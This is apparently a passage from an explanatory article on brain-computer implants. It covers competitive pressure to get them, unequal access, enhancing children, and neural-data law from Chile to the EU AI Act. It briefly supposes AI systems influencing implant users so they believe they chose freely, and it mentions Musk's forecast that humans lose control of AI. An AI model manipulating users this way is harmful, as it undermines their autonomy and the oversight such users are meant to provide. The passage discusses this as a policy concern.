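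Competition could pressure people into getting implants, even though nobody proposes forcing them. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for ten jobs. If ten of them get implants that make them better at the work, they get the jobs. The other 90 then have a reason to get implants too. Once all 100 have them, each has the same one-in-ten chance as before, but has also had brain surgery. If the implants make people better at something valuable, such as catching dangerous mistakes, much of the benefit goes to others, while the applicants take the risk.

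The law can remove some of this pressure. Since 2006, Wisconsin has banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips implanted, and several other American states have similar laws. Such a law would stop a company from ordering the engineer to have an operation, but it would protect her less if the company promoted the colleagues who produced the most, and they all had implants. To protect her then, the law would have to stop employers from rewarding the advantage that would make people want an implant.

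Not everyone who wanted an implant could get one. Musk said in December 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high volume production" in 2026. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor Inbrain, estimates that this means hundreds to low thousands of implants a year in the near term, according to the NATO Association of Canada. If implants improved people's abilities, the first few thousand buyers would have a large advantage. Quartz warns of a "super-class" of enhanced people, and The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, predicts that rich users will buy better memory while poorer ones mainly supply data.

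Prices often fall, as they did for mobile phones, and governments could pay for implants, as many already do for cochlear implants. But later access helps less if early users can turn a few years' lead into lasting wealth or power, which is a particular problem for Musk's hope of spreading intelligence widely. A small number of implants might be enough to keep AI under human control, but then someone has to choose the few people who would direct the most powerful AI systems.

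### Children

Adults can decide for themselves whether to connect their brains to AI, but parents might make that choice for their children. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink's or a similar technology can increase their intelligence. He hopes to take advantage of young brains' greater ability to adapt. The column also reports a reply from Matthew MacDougall, Neuralink's head surgeon, who suggests that Wang may be planning a family around capabilities that don't work as he imagines.

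Wang is right that age can matter. Cochlear implants help children born deaf learn spoken language much better if surgeons put them in during the first few years of life. Waiting until the child could consent would lose most of the benefit, so most people let parents decide. Someone who expected an AI interface to work the same way could argue that waiting would also deprive a child of something.

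Doctors know what a cochlear implant does for a deaf child because they have followed many thousands of these children, but no one has shown that any implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. A child given an implant for that purpose at age two would need it to last 80 years or face repeated operations to replace it, and would depend on companies that may not survive that long. The parents would be choosing the implant for someone who might have preferred not to have it.

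The plan would also come too late if Musk is right that people will probably have lost control of AI by about 2036, because a child who received an implant in 2030 would not start work until around 2050.

### The law so far

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled in favour of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had supported the amendment. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, which had kept recordings of his brain activity for research. The court ordered the company to delete them.

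Four US states had passed laws on neural data by November 2025, according to Scientific American. Colorado and California acted first, in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed. The new laws mostly extend existing privacy laws, for example by treating recordings of the nervous system as sensitive data. In September 2025, three US senators introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect such data.

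Such laws are clearly needed. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell brain-recording devices to consumers and found that nearly all of the companies gave themselves full control over their users' data. But Farahany and the ethicist Marcello Ienca object that the laws concentrate on raw recordings. A company could combine the recordings with other data to infer someone's mental health or political views, and sell the inference. The wording of Chile's amendment seems to leave courts more room to prevent this.

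In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against using neurotechnology on children except as treatment, which would rule out Wang's plan, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so it will have an effect only where governments turn it into law.

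All of these rules mainly protect privacy. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces. But to enforce the ban, someone has to notice that an AI has influenced a person who may sincerely believe she made up her own mind.

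Farahany and her colleagues would go further and give the makers of brain–computer interfaces a fiduciary duty to act in the user's best interests, as doctors and lawyers must for their clients. She told Scientific American that she now worries less about where brain data go than about what an AI does on the device. Such a duty would suit patients well, but for people who oversee AI it would also have to address conflicts of interest, because a company that makes both the implant and the AI would profit when the user approved the AI's work. Many countries bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. A similar rule for implants would bar people from using a Neuralink implant to oversee Grok, since Musk controls the companies that make both.
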